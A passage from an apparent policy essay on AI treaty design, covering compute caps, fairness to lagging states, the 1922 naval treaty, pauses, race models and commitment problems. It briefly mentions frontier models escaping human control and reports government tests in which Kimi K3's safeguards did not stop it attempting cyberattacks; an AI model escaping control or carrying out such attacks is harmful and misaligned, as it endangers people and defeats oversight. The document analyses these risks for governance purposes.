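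Accounting like Kyoto's would not count a training run moved abroad against the company's home state, because Kyoto recorded emissions where they took place, not where the goods were consumed. An AI treaty could count each run against both the state where the chips are and the home state of the company that ordered it. The American rules of November 2026 on renting chips in third countries address the same problem. But if an engineer resigned in Arden and founded a new company in Corin using chips there, neither method would count its runs against Arden.

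The usual leakage rate would also understate the danger. If Arden cancels ten training runs and one of them goes ahead in Corin instead, the rate is 10 per cent. For carbon dioxide, that would leave 90 per cent of the benefit. But if any one of the ten models could escape human control, the run in Corin might restore much of the risk that the cancellations were meant to remove.

A permanent exemption is harder to defend for AI than for emissions, mainly because of how much harm one exempt country could do. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whether it comes from Kenya or Texas, so a country with low emissions does little damage by itself. Finke assumes that the most important AI risks threaten all of humanity, wherever the development takes place. If so, a single exempt developer could endanger everyone, including the people of the exempt country. Someone who thinks the main danger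 is gradual job loss, or an arms race between the two leaders, would have less reason to object to exemptions.

An exemption could be harmless if the exempt state were too poor to train a dangerous model, but it would then be worth little to that state. The exemption becomes both valuable and dangerous only when the state can train models that the leading states are forbidden to train.

The fairness arguments also apply only partly to AI. Rich countries' past emissions are still warming the planet, and poorer countries need energy to develop. Past training runs have not used up a shared resource in the same way, and most countries need to run AI models more than they need to train the largest ones. A lagging state could reasonably answer that the leaders created the danger and kept the profits. This seems a better argument for making the leaders pay than for letting another country take the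 same risk.

The one change Montreal's approach would need is that the ceiling would have to bind every state from the first day, because a ten-year delay would let a close follower like Belmar exceed it in the meantime. Lagging states could still get extra time for obligations that are less dangerous to delay, such as moving small university clusters into monitored buildings.

A fund could pay for those moves, for inspections and for local computing centres. It would be harder to compensate India for agreeing not to build a frontier model, because nobody knows what the model would have been worth, whereas engineers can estimate the cost of converting a refrigerator factory.

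The MIRI draft's limits on chip sales to outsiders would work much like the Montreal Protocol's trade measures, but the draft has no comparable fund and gives ordinary members no vote. China and India refused to join the Montreal Protocol until they won the fund and an equal say in running it. A lagging state could make the same demand before joining an AI treaty.

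## How a cap on new training can protect existing models and chips

Kyoto's targets were explicitly based on each country's past emissions, but a cap on AI training can favour incumbents even if it sets the same ceiling for every state. The cap restricts only new runs, and states start with very different models, chips, factories and engineers.

Under a cap on new training, a state can lawfully use models trained with up to max(M, C) operations, where M is the compute of the largest model it has already trained and C is the cap. The MIRI draft sets the cap at 10^24 operations and lets existing models run. If a company in a leading state already has a model that took 5 × 10^26 operations, that state keeps a model with 500 times the compute allowed for any new one. A state that has trained nothing is limited to the cap. The cap would protect all of the 50 to 100 models that Scher and colleagues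 counted above their line in mid-2025.

Without a cap, a leading model loses its advantage as competitors release better ones, often within months. A cap on new training could keep a model that its owner would have replaced in a year among the best in the world for as long as the agreement lasts.

### How long a newcomer would have to wait

A newcomer can still catch up if training becomes more efficient, because the same 10^24 operations then produce a better model each year. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of g every year, a newcomer training at the cap matches the old model after

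t = ln(M/C) ÷ ln g

years. With M/C at 500 and threefold yearly gains, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, the wait is about 5.7 years. At sixfold it is about 3.5 years. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett reports estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold, and at the top of that range the newcomer would need only 18 months.

| Compute of the old model | Multiple of the cap | Wait at 3× a year | Wait at 6× a year | Wait at 60× a year |
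|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 10 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
| 10^26 | 100 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 5 × 10^26 | 500 | 5.7 years | 3.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 10^27 | 1,000 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size would shorten the 5.7-year wait by about 1.8 years.

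All these figures assume that the gains continue and that the newcomer hears about them. Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts the research that produces these gains. If the ban worked completely, g would be 1, and the newcomer would never catch up.

Lowering the cap would have the same result. Barnett argues that governments would have to lower it if developers could train a catastrophically dangerous model under it. If governments cut the cap by a factor of three each year to match threefold gains, the newcomer's best model would never improve. The cap is meant to prevent that improvement, but the leader's best model would remain better than the newcomer's.

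Openly released weights reduce this protection. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models like these. On the first day of a cap, a newcomer could therefore run a model that it would need about a year and a half to match by itself, if training efficiency tripled each year. Owners of closed models, by contrast, can raise the price of access or refuse it. A company that expected a cap might also stop releasing weights beforehand, because the cap would make its closed models more valuable.

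A latecomer should still compare the cap with what would happen without one. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute used to train frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. If Corin can never afford a run above 10^24 operations, three more years of such growth would widen the gap from 500-fold to about 45,000-fold. A cap would prevent that. Belmar would lose far more from the cap than Corin, because it could have kept up with much of the growth.

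### Chips, factories and engineers

A cap on new training leaves existing chips in use, and their owners can keep buying more. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A state with many chips could run more copies of its existing model each year, or let each copy work longer on a hard problem, which can improve the answer. If the agreement collapsed, that state would have more chips for training than it had at the start.

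Chip-making capacity is a less clear case because much of it is in Taiwan, and China is a latecomer. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could be around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. A cap on training alone would not affect that gap. The MIRI draft might preserve it, since Article VIII also restricts "advancements in the fabrication" of AI chips. It is unclear whether a Chinese factory would break this rule by mastering a process that TSMC has used for years.

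Expertise is the hardest advantage for a treaty to limit. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget to build a frontier model. Such people learned much of what they know by doing very large training runs, and under a cap nobody else could lawfully learn it that way. Article VIII would also forbid members to teach or publish prohibited research, so a Brazilian laboratory might hire one of these engineers and still be unable to use everything she knew. If the halt lasted several decades, this advantage would fade as people retired.

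### National shares under three different rules

Estimates of who has the world's AI computing power depend on what analysts count. Epoch AI counted large clusters by location, and later used customs records and production data to estimate where chips have gone since 2022. It also estimates shares by owner: Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*), and Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71 per cent.

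| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power delivered, 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | About 10% |
| Large clusters by location, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| Chips by owner, end of 2025 | 71% for five companies alone | Just over 5% |

The American share of new computing power is rising. It was 60 to 63 per cent each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that draws on Epoch's data. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of the computing power, because its chips are weaker on average, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, puts the European Union's share of computing power below 5 per cent.

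None of these counts shows exactly who can use the chips. Customers can use many of these systems remotely, as Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that China gets about a fifth of its computing power through remote access. Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total.

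The delivery figures are still good enough to compare rules. If the world's stock is 100 units, the United States has 72, China has 10 and all other states together have 18. This comparison assumes that none of those other states has more than 10.

| Rule for chips | United States | China | All others | American lead over China | American share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present holdings | 72 | 10 | 18 | 7.2 to 1 | 72% |
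| Every state gives up half | 36 | 5 | 9 | 7.2 to 1 | 72% |
| Common ceiling of 36 | 36 | 10 | 18 | 3.6 to 1 | 56% |
| Common ceiling of 10 | 10 | 10 | 18 | 1 to 1 | 26% |

A freeze could help followers by stopping the American share of chips from growing. If the stock doubled and 78 per cent of the new chips went to the United States, its share would rise to 75 per cent. But a freeze would leave nothing for a country that was about to open its first large data centre. It would also reward whoever bought the most chips before it began. Barnett worries that states expecting a ban might stockpile computing power to keep some of it unmonitored. A freeze based on past holdings would give them a reason to stockpile declared chips as well.

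The equal cut passes the sacrifice test, since the United States would give up 36 units and China 5, but it fails the position test because the US lead stays at 7.2 to 1.

Only a common ceiling would change each country's share of chips. With a ceiling of 36 units, the United States would give up half its chips and no other country would give up any. With a ceiling of 10, it would lose 86 per cent, and it is hard to imagine any president signing that. As with training runs that move abroad, the rule would have to count chips by owner as well as by location.

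### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

Five naval powers once agreed to both real reductions and fixed shares. On November 12, 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) totaling about 846,000 tons. Half of the ships were still under construction. He asked Britain to scrap about 583,000 tons and Japan about 449,000. The final lists differed somewhat from his proposal. The five governments signed the treaty on February 6, 1922, and it set a maximum tonnage for each of them.

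| State | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Capital ships relative to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |

Hughes based his proposed ratio on the existing strength of the fleets, so the treaty made the 1921 ranking binding. Japan wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage and settled for 60. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap. The Americans and the British each got two new ships as compensation, which kept the ratio close to what Hughes had proposed.

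Whether this was a bad bargain for Japan depends on the alternative. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, thought Japan could not win a building race against a much richer country. If he was right, 60 per cent under a treaty was better than what Japan would have had without one. Many of his officers saw the ratio as an insult and a danger.

By 1934 their view had won. Japan demanded a common upper limit for all navies, and the United States refused. American officials argued that their fleet had to cover two oceans, so equal tonnage would make Japan the stronger power in the western Pacific. Japan gave notice on December 29, 1934, and the treaty expired on December 31, 1936. Within a year, Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, compared with the treaty's limit of 35,000 tons for a single ship.

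The ratio was only part of the reason, since Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931 and was turning away from international agreements in general. But the treaty had no rule that let Japan earn a larger share, so Japan could get one only by persuading the others to renegotiate or by leaving. A chip agreement with fixed national shares would put China or India in the same position.

The treaty restricted the size of cruisers but not their total tonnage, and the navies competed in cruisers until another treaty limited total tonnage in 1930. Similarly, if a cap covers training but not the chips that run models, the leading states will presumably compete in those chips.

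### Four remedies and their safety costs

Retiring old models would remove the inequality between the leader's models and everyone else's. A ban on selling them would be fairly easy to check, because a company cannot serve millions of customers in secret. Proving that the models had been deleted would be as hard as under Miotti's ban on possession. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at only about a terabyte. By the MIRI draft's figures, 16 H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so a retired model of that size could run on a cluster too small to require registration. The drawback for safety is that honest governments would give up their best models, including any they use to defend against cyberattacks, while dishonest ones kept theirs in reserve.

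Requiring larger cuts from larger holders suits chips better, because inspectors can count chips. The INF Treaty did this for missiles. A chip treaty could require each state to give up half of its holdings above 10 units. The United States would then go from 72 units to 41 and China would keep its 10, so the US lead would fall to 4.1 to 1.

Hidden chips matter more as the cut gets deeper. If China concealed five units, it would still be far behind an American stock of 72, but if both countries were cut to 10, it would have 50% more than the United States. Epoch AI estimates smuggled chips at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The gap between those figures is about two-thirds of China's estimated total, so neither side could be sure that a deep cut had made them equal. China would have the same worry about hidden American chips.

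Letting latecomers expand up to a ceiling would meet the demand that Japan made in 1934. The added danger depends on how high the ceiling is. At 10^24 operations, a newcomer could not get near the leader's old models for years. At 5 × 10^26, every state that could afford it might train a model as large as the leader's best, and the objection that equality spreads the danger becomes serious. Suppose each developer at that level independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year. With two developers, the yearly chance of at least one disaster is about 2 per cent. With 20, it is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 per cent. Newcomers might be more careful than OpenAI and Anthropic were in 2026, but they would have to be about ten times as careful to keep the total at 2 per cent.

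India could reply that Barnett would let existing models keep running because he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. If he is right, an equally capable Indian model should be no more dangerous, and if he is wrong, the leaders should stop using theirs. This is a good argument about models, but it does not cover training them. Nobody can predict exactly what a training run of that size will produce, and a team with the chips and skill to match an existing model is close to being able to surpass it. Barnett also thinks the spread of AI hardware might be effectively irreversible. The danger of spreading AI is therefore a strong reason to refuse India the training run, but a much weaker reason to refuse it the use of an existing model.

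Shared access would let latecomers use existing models without training their own. Online access is safest because the owner can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Placing copies of the weights in other countries is riskier, because a thief needs only one badly guarded copy and a few chips to run it.

But a leading state can also withdraw access for its own reasons, as Chinese companies that rent chips abroad have just learned. ChinaTalk estimates that rented clusters provide a third of the computing power that China can use to train its most advanced models. The American rule of November 16 requires a licence for such rentals above the equivalent of about 760 H100s and gives existing providers 90 days to get one. A treaty on shared access could let the owner suspend individual users for misuse but require a joint vote with the recipient states before anyone could cut off a whole country.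 This would also create a safety risk, because a government that was itself misusing the model would keep its access while the others deliberated.

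## Whether a pause lets others catch up, and whether that helps

Under a lasting cap, newcomers gain on the leader only as training becomes more efficient. If only the leader pauses, others can catch up much faster because they keep training at full scale. How much they gain depends on how far behind they were and whether they can maintain their pace when the leader stops releasing new models for them to learn from.

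### How far behind the followers are

China's lag is usually measured by how long ago an American model first performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. Epoch AI measured it this way using its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and found that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023, with a low of four months and a high of 14. Finke adopts the seven-month figure, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months, and the MIRI draft assumes about six.

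Gaps in scores are easier to misread. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford's figure of 2.7 per cent as near parity. According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), the figure compares ratings on Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means people would prefer the American answer about 56 per cent of the time. The scale has no natural zero, so a percentage of the total means little, and nobody can convert it directly into months. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3 per cent as the lowest on record, although Stanford's figure had been lower.

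The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), found it only about a month and a half behind on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis that gives a lot of weight to agents and short programming tasks. On Epoch's index, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The post's central estimates were that Chinese developers would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview roughly nine to 11 months after its April release. This forecast gap is the relevant one for judging a pause, but it is also less certain.

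Kimi K3 did worse at hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In another test, of 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates, according to NDTV, that the leading Chinese open-weight models perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

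Epoch AI finds that open-weight models in general have lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026, with a gap of 8 points on its index. But the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. The four-month and seven-month figures can differ because the frontier moves in jumps. Just after a big release, the best open model may be only a few months behind in time but far behind in ability.

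| What is compared | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | Epoch AI's index | 7 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | US government tests | About 8 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis' index | About 1.5 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Chinese developers and Claude Mythos Preview | Forecast by scaling01 | 9 to 11 months |
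| Open and closed models, 2026 | Epoch AI's index | 4 months on average |

The DeepSeek figure comes from CAISI (2026), the American half of the team that tested Kimi K3. The most recent estimate also points to a longer lag. Ahmed (2026) reported on November 27, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

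### A twelve-month pause by the leader alone

Suppose a follower starts g months behind and the leader pauses for P months. If the follower advances at a fraction r of its normal pace, it ends

g − rP

months behind. A negative result means that it is ahead.

If the leader is seven months ahead and pauses for 12 months, a follower working at full pace catches up after seven months and ends the pause five months ahead. A follower that had been learning from the leader's releases might slow to half pace without them, and it would then end the pause one month behind.

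| Follower's pace | 4-month gap | 7-month gap | 11-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 8 months ahead | 5 months ahead | 1 month ahead |
| Three-quarters | 5 months ahead | 2 months ahead | 2 months behind |
| Half | 2 months ahead | 1 month behind | 5 months behind |
| A quarter | 1 month behind | 4 months behind | 8 months behind |

Belmar's pace may also change during the pause. While it is behind Arden, it can study models that already exist, but once it catches up, it has to work out the next steps itself. If it moves at full pace for seven months and at half pace for the other five, it finishes two and a half months ahead.

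All of this assumes that the leader really stops. In *America First*, the blogger mtslive notes that companies could slow their public releases without slowing their internal work much. Belmar would then seem to catch up while Arden's unreleased models stayed ahead. Scaling01 suspected something like this was already happening in July, with OpenAI and Anthropic holding back their most capable models.

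### How much the followers depend on the frontier

*America First* asks whether the United States could slow AI development worldwide by pausing on its own. If Chinese companies mostly copy American models, they would have nothing new to copy during a pause. Mtslive admits this is speculation and would like someone to measure how much each foreign release depends on American models.

The best available number is an estimate of distillation's effect by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which Heffernan reports second-hand. The institute estimated that America's roughly 16-fold advantage in training compute would give it a lead of about 13 months without distillation, and that distillation closes about half of that gap. The 13-month figure is plausible. If frontier compute grows a little over fourfold a year and training becomes three times more efficient each year, effective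 compute grows about 13-fold a year, so a 16-fold advantage is worth ln 16 ÷ ln 13, or 1.08 years.

Even if distillation does halve the gap, a pause would not necessarily slow Belmar to half pace. Arden's existing models would still be on sale, and Belmar could keep learning from them until it caught up. Its dependence on Arden would slow it down only after that. Distillation is therefore a weak reason to expect a follower to stay behind, though it is a better reason to doubt that the follower would get far ahead. Arden could also cut off access to its existing models, but it would then be restricting Belmar as well as itself.

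Chinese developers also contribute their own ideas. Mtslive credits them with several techniques that American companies now use. Scaling01 calculates that Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index have risen faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025, even though Chinese developers have fewer chips. Distillation might explain part of this, but it might also be because following is easier than leading, or because developers were training for the skills this index rewards.

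The dependence on foreign chips, whether rented or smuggled, is more lasting. An American pause on training would not by itself cut off either supply. It could even free American-owned chips for Chinese companies to rent, and only export rules would prevent that leakage.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that China's other strengths would matter much during a pause. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it cannot turn the extra power into AI without advanced chips and memory. DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions six years later. Much recent progress comes from post-training, the stage after a model has learned from general text, and Chinese companies still buy some of the specialised data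 for it.

The influence of published research is harder to assess because it leaves few traces. A pause that covered publishing as well as training would presumably slow Belmar, which has more to learn from Arden's papers than Arden has from Belmar's. Overall, a Chinese developer would probably advance at well over half its normal pace while it was behind, and more slowly once it caught up. If so, a year-long American pause would end with the two sides close to parity, perhaps with a small Chinese lead.

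### A joint pause, and the states further back

If the United States and China paused together, the gap between them would stay at seven months and the countries behind them would gain on both. If the next closest state starts 24 months behind, in line with the MIRI draft's estimate, then after a year of the pause it would be 12 months behind if it worked at full pace, and 18 months behind at half pace.

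The leaders' advantage may be shorter than two years. Epoch AI gives Mistral Medium 3, a French model from May 2025, a score of 134.9, which an American model had passed by September 2024, eight months earlier. But Epoch's range for the French model is wide, and its lower end is slightly below the score of GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. The lag at that time could therefore have been anywhere from eight months to more than two years.

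Corin trains no large models, so a pause wouldn't bring it closer to producing one, but it might gain as a user. If American companies paused and Chinese ones went on releasing open weights, Corin could soon download a model about as good as the best American one. Chinese companies might become less willing to release weights, though, since they would have more to sell if their models were the best in the world. In a joint pause, the Chinese developers would stop too, and the best open models would remain a few months behind the closed ones. Corin would still get a year to protect its hospitals and banks against AI-driven hacking, a benefit that doesn't depend on where it ranks.

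### Whether a closer race is better

The main argument for letting others catch up is that a large lead could give one company or state too much power. The Institute for Progress warns that a company whose internal models are far better than anyone else's could gain great economic power, or a large advantage in hacking and persuasion. A state in the same position would also have an army. An essay in Lawfare argues that coming second in the AI race could mean annihilation if war broke out against an opponent with unassailable military dominance. A government that believes this has a strong reason to take risks to avoid falling behind, and would have less reason to take them if the gap were small.

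Catching up could also make a follower more willing to sign an agreement. Belmar would lose much less from a limit that froze it a month behind Arden than from one that froze it a year behind, as the Japanese navy's resentment of its 60 per cent suggests. But if Belmar expected to overtake Arden soon, it might prefer to wait, while Arden would become eager to sign. The best time for an agreement is probably when the two are nearly level and neither is sure who will be ahead next year.

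The argument against letting others catch up is that every extra frontier developer adds to the risk of a disaster, and newcomers may take fewer precautions. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests. For the American models, the two agencies had switched off the safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights, so it can no longer withdraw the model or control how people use it.

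A larger lead may also help a treaty end at the right time. Finke argues that a leader with a larger lead can favour a condition for lifting limits that closely tracks the real danger, even if that condition is harder to verify. A leader with a rival just behind would presumably want something easier to check, such as a fixed date, even if the danger had not passed by then.

### What race models predict

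*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known model of how the closeness of a race affects caution. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

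A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, the team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile only if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which means that s is greater than Δ/e. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of

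s = Δ/e,

up to a maximum of 1. It has no reason to choose less, since that would only increase its own risk of disaster.

The size of the lead limits how cautious the leader can be. Suppose making the AI fully safe would delay a team by 14 months, and enmity is at its maximum. A leader with a seven-month advantage can spend all seven months on safety, which gives s = 0.5 and a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If the follower closes the gap to one month, s falls to 1/14 and the chance of disaster rises to 93 per cent. With enmity at 0.5, the seven-month leader can be completely safe, but the one-month leader still faces an 86 per cent chance of disaster.

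These results depend on the size of the lead, not on who has it. In the earlier example, a follower at full pace ended five months ahead, which would give a 64 per cent chance of disaster at maximum enmity, compared with 93 per cent after the half-pace follower's near tie. In the model, being overtaken decisively is therefore safer than a near tie, though an American president would care a great deal about the difference between those two outcomes for reasons other than safety.

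Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also find that extra teams can increase the danger and, more surprisingly, that information can too. In a race between two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5 if neither knows any capability, including its own. If both teams know both capabilities, average safety falls to a third, which is the average gap between their capabilities. With five fully informed teams, average safety is a sixth.

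That result may not apply to treaties that depend on inspections, even though inspectors would tell each side how close the other is, because the model contains no treaty. If an agreement made both teams add the same amount of safety, their order would stay the same and the danger would fall. The model therefore supports a joint limit at least as well as it supports a large lead.

It is also unclear how long safety work would delay a leading team. Astral Codex Ten argues that the effect of safety rules on the race with China is so small that "even the sign is uncertain". If full safety delayed a team by two weeks instead of 14 months, a one-month lead would be more than enough. MIRI's researchers would say that safety could take decades, in which case no realistic lead would be enough.

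*To Regulate or Not*, a 2020 paper by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues, presents a later model that adds time by having developers choose repeatedly between careful work and faster work that risks a setback. When the prize can be reached quickly, developers who ignore safety win. When it is far off, ignoring safety is no longer a sure way to win, and developers can even be more cautious than is best for society. A seven-month gap may thus matter much more if transformative AI is a year away than if it is 20 years away. By the same logic, an early pause that lets others catch up would be less dangerous than a late one.

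Neither model has been tested much. According to scaling01, OpenAI and Anthropic were on nearly the same trajectory in 2026, so *Racing to the Precipice* would predict very little caution from either. Yet both paused some of their work that summer. Fear of regulators or lawsuits may have contributed, but the companies acted as though safety had some value even in a close race.

### Spending a lead on safety

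Those who want the United States to widen its lead usually say it would use the extra time to be careful. Anthropic thinks action against distillation and export-control evasion could make it possible to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". The Institute for Progress recommends stricter controls on chips and chip-making equipment to give the United States more time and leverage to manage the risks of automated AI research. It also wants Washington to use the dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification, so it does not treat the lead as a substitute for an agreement.

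A larger lead would allow a longer slowdown under Amodei's condition, and the United States could stop to fix a serious problem without needing China's agreement.

Qian objects that people who want the United States to get further ahead before slowing down do not say how large a lead would be enough. None of the advocates Qian spoke to in Washington had a clear answer to "How far ahead is far ahead?", and their policies implied that a larger lead was always better. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down, because the anxiety about China does not depend on the measured gap. For example, 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts", and someone with that view would probably be reluctant to give up seven months.

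Others reject the plan altogether. The speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's treaty proposal, says that racing ahead of China would yield only a couple of months for safety work. The Lawfare essay argues that a race for AI supremacy is misguided even for the winner, because each side has to risk coming second.

Much of this disagreement is about how long it takes to make AI safe. If it takes six months, the United States' current lead of seven months is enough. If it takes ten years, even a 24-month lead would be too short, and only an agreement with China could provide the time. Widening the lead to 24 months makes the difference only if the work takes between seven and 24 months, and nobody has shown that it does.

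## Which commitments a lagging state could believe

An agreement meant to allow ten years of safety research has to last ten years, but a promise that suits a leading state when it signs may stop suiting it before the ten years are up. This commitment problem is worse for a weaker state, which usually cannot make the leader keep its word.

### Why a sincere promise can fail

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon used a simple model to show that two states can fight even when both prefer a deal. Suppose two states, Arden and Belmar, disagree over how to divide something worth 1 a year. Each values each year's share a tenth less than the previous year's, so having all of it for ever is worth 10. If they fight this year, each has an even chance of winning all of it, but the war would leave each worse off by 1. Fighting now is therefore worth 4 to each state,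 while an equal split for ever is worth 5, so both prefer the split.

But Arden is growing stronger, and from next year it would have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war. Arden could then demand nine-tenths of the total, because Belmar would do no better by fighting. Even if Arden gave Belmar everything this year, Belmar could expect only 1.9 altogether. Belmar therefore does better by fighting now, while the odds are even.

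Nobody in this model lies or misjudges anyone else. Arden might sincerely offer an equal split, but Belmar can see that Arden will have a reason to ask for more once it is stronger.

Short of war, a lagging AI state can refuse to sign a treaty and keep training models while it still has the chips and engineers. Fearon's account of Finland in 1939 helps to explain why it might. The Finns refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because they feared Stalin would use them to press for more. The refusal may have contributed to a war that both sides wanted to avoid. A state that closes its AI programme under a treaty makes a similar concession, because it will be weaker the next time the leader wants to change the terms.

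Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They think AI makes the commitment problem harder. A leader that gains enough power may stop fearing penalties that once deterred it, since a sum that looks enormous today could be trivial after years of AI-driven growth. Its aims may also change, through an election or because power changes what its officials want. (An election was enough to end American support for the thirteen steps on nuclear disarmament.)

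### Paying now and paying later

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explains why a corporation would want the right to be sued, which textbooks list among its privileges. A company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract. States can rarely bind themselves this way, because they can usually refuse to appear before an international court. Schelling's alternative is to change the facts so that a state no longer gains by breaking its promise. For example, two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy the island's usefulness.

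*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for a government to make its word costly. It can sink costs by paying them at once, as when it mobilises troops. It can also tie its hands by ensuring that it will suffer later if it breaks its word, for instance by making a public promise that voters would punish it for abandoning. In the paper's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands.

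Neither method transfers easily to AI. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, especially if the United States seemed to gain from it. They also argue that sunk costs reveal little about a state that expects a decisive advantage. A leading state that secretly plans to dominate others has even more to gain from keeping them calm than a sincere one does, so it would accept the same sunk costs and wait.

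If they are right, Belmar should value the destruction of 100,000 chips because Arden no longer has them, not as proof that Arden means well. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising an army both costs money and improves a state's chances if war comes, so a single act can sink costs and tie hands. Destroying chips similarly costs money and makes a later breach slower and more expensive.

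Patell and Guest are somewhat more hopeful about deposits. The leader would place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its promise. But if Arden would gain $100 billion from a breach and inspectors had an even chance of catching it, the deposit would have to exceed $200 billion. If a breach would bring lasting control of the world economy, no deposit would be large enough.

They also consider building AI systems that would refuse to help their own government threaten other countries. But developers can't yet make such refusals reliable, and the government would find it very hard to prove to a foreign government that it had no unrestricted system elsewhere.

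### Five tests of a commitment

The durability test in the opening section was whether a lagging state could count on a limit lasting. The historical cases and the events of 2026 suggest five narrower questions.

1. Is there a dated deliverable? Negotiators finished the nuclear test ban by their 1996 deadline, but most of the other disarmament pledges had no date to miss.
2. Does the leader pay a cost at the start? In 1995 the states without nuclear weapons paid first, by extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanently.
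3. Can lagging states inspect? Brazil and Egypt had to rely on what the nuclear-weapon states chose to publish.
4. Is the reconstitution time long? The United States tested a formerly banned missile 16 days after the INF Treaty ended.
5. Does a breach have an automatic consequence? Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and owed nobody anything.

The table applies these tests to seven commitments, each in a form that someone has drafted or carried out. The cap and the register come from the MIRI draft, and the vote comes from the earlier treaty text with a 15-seat council.

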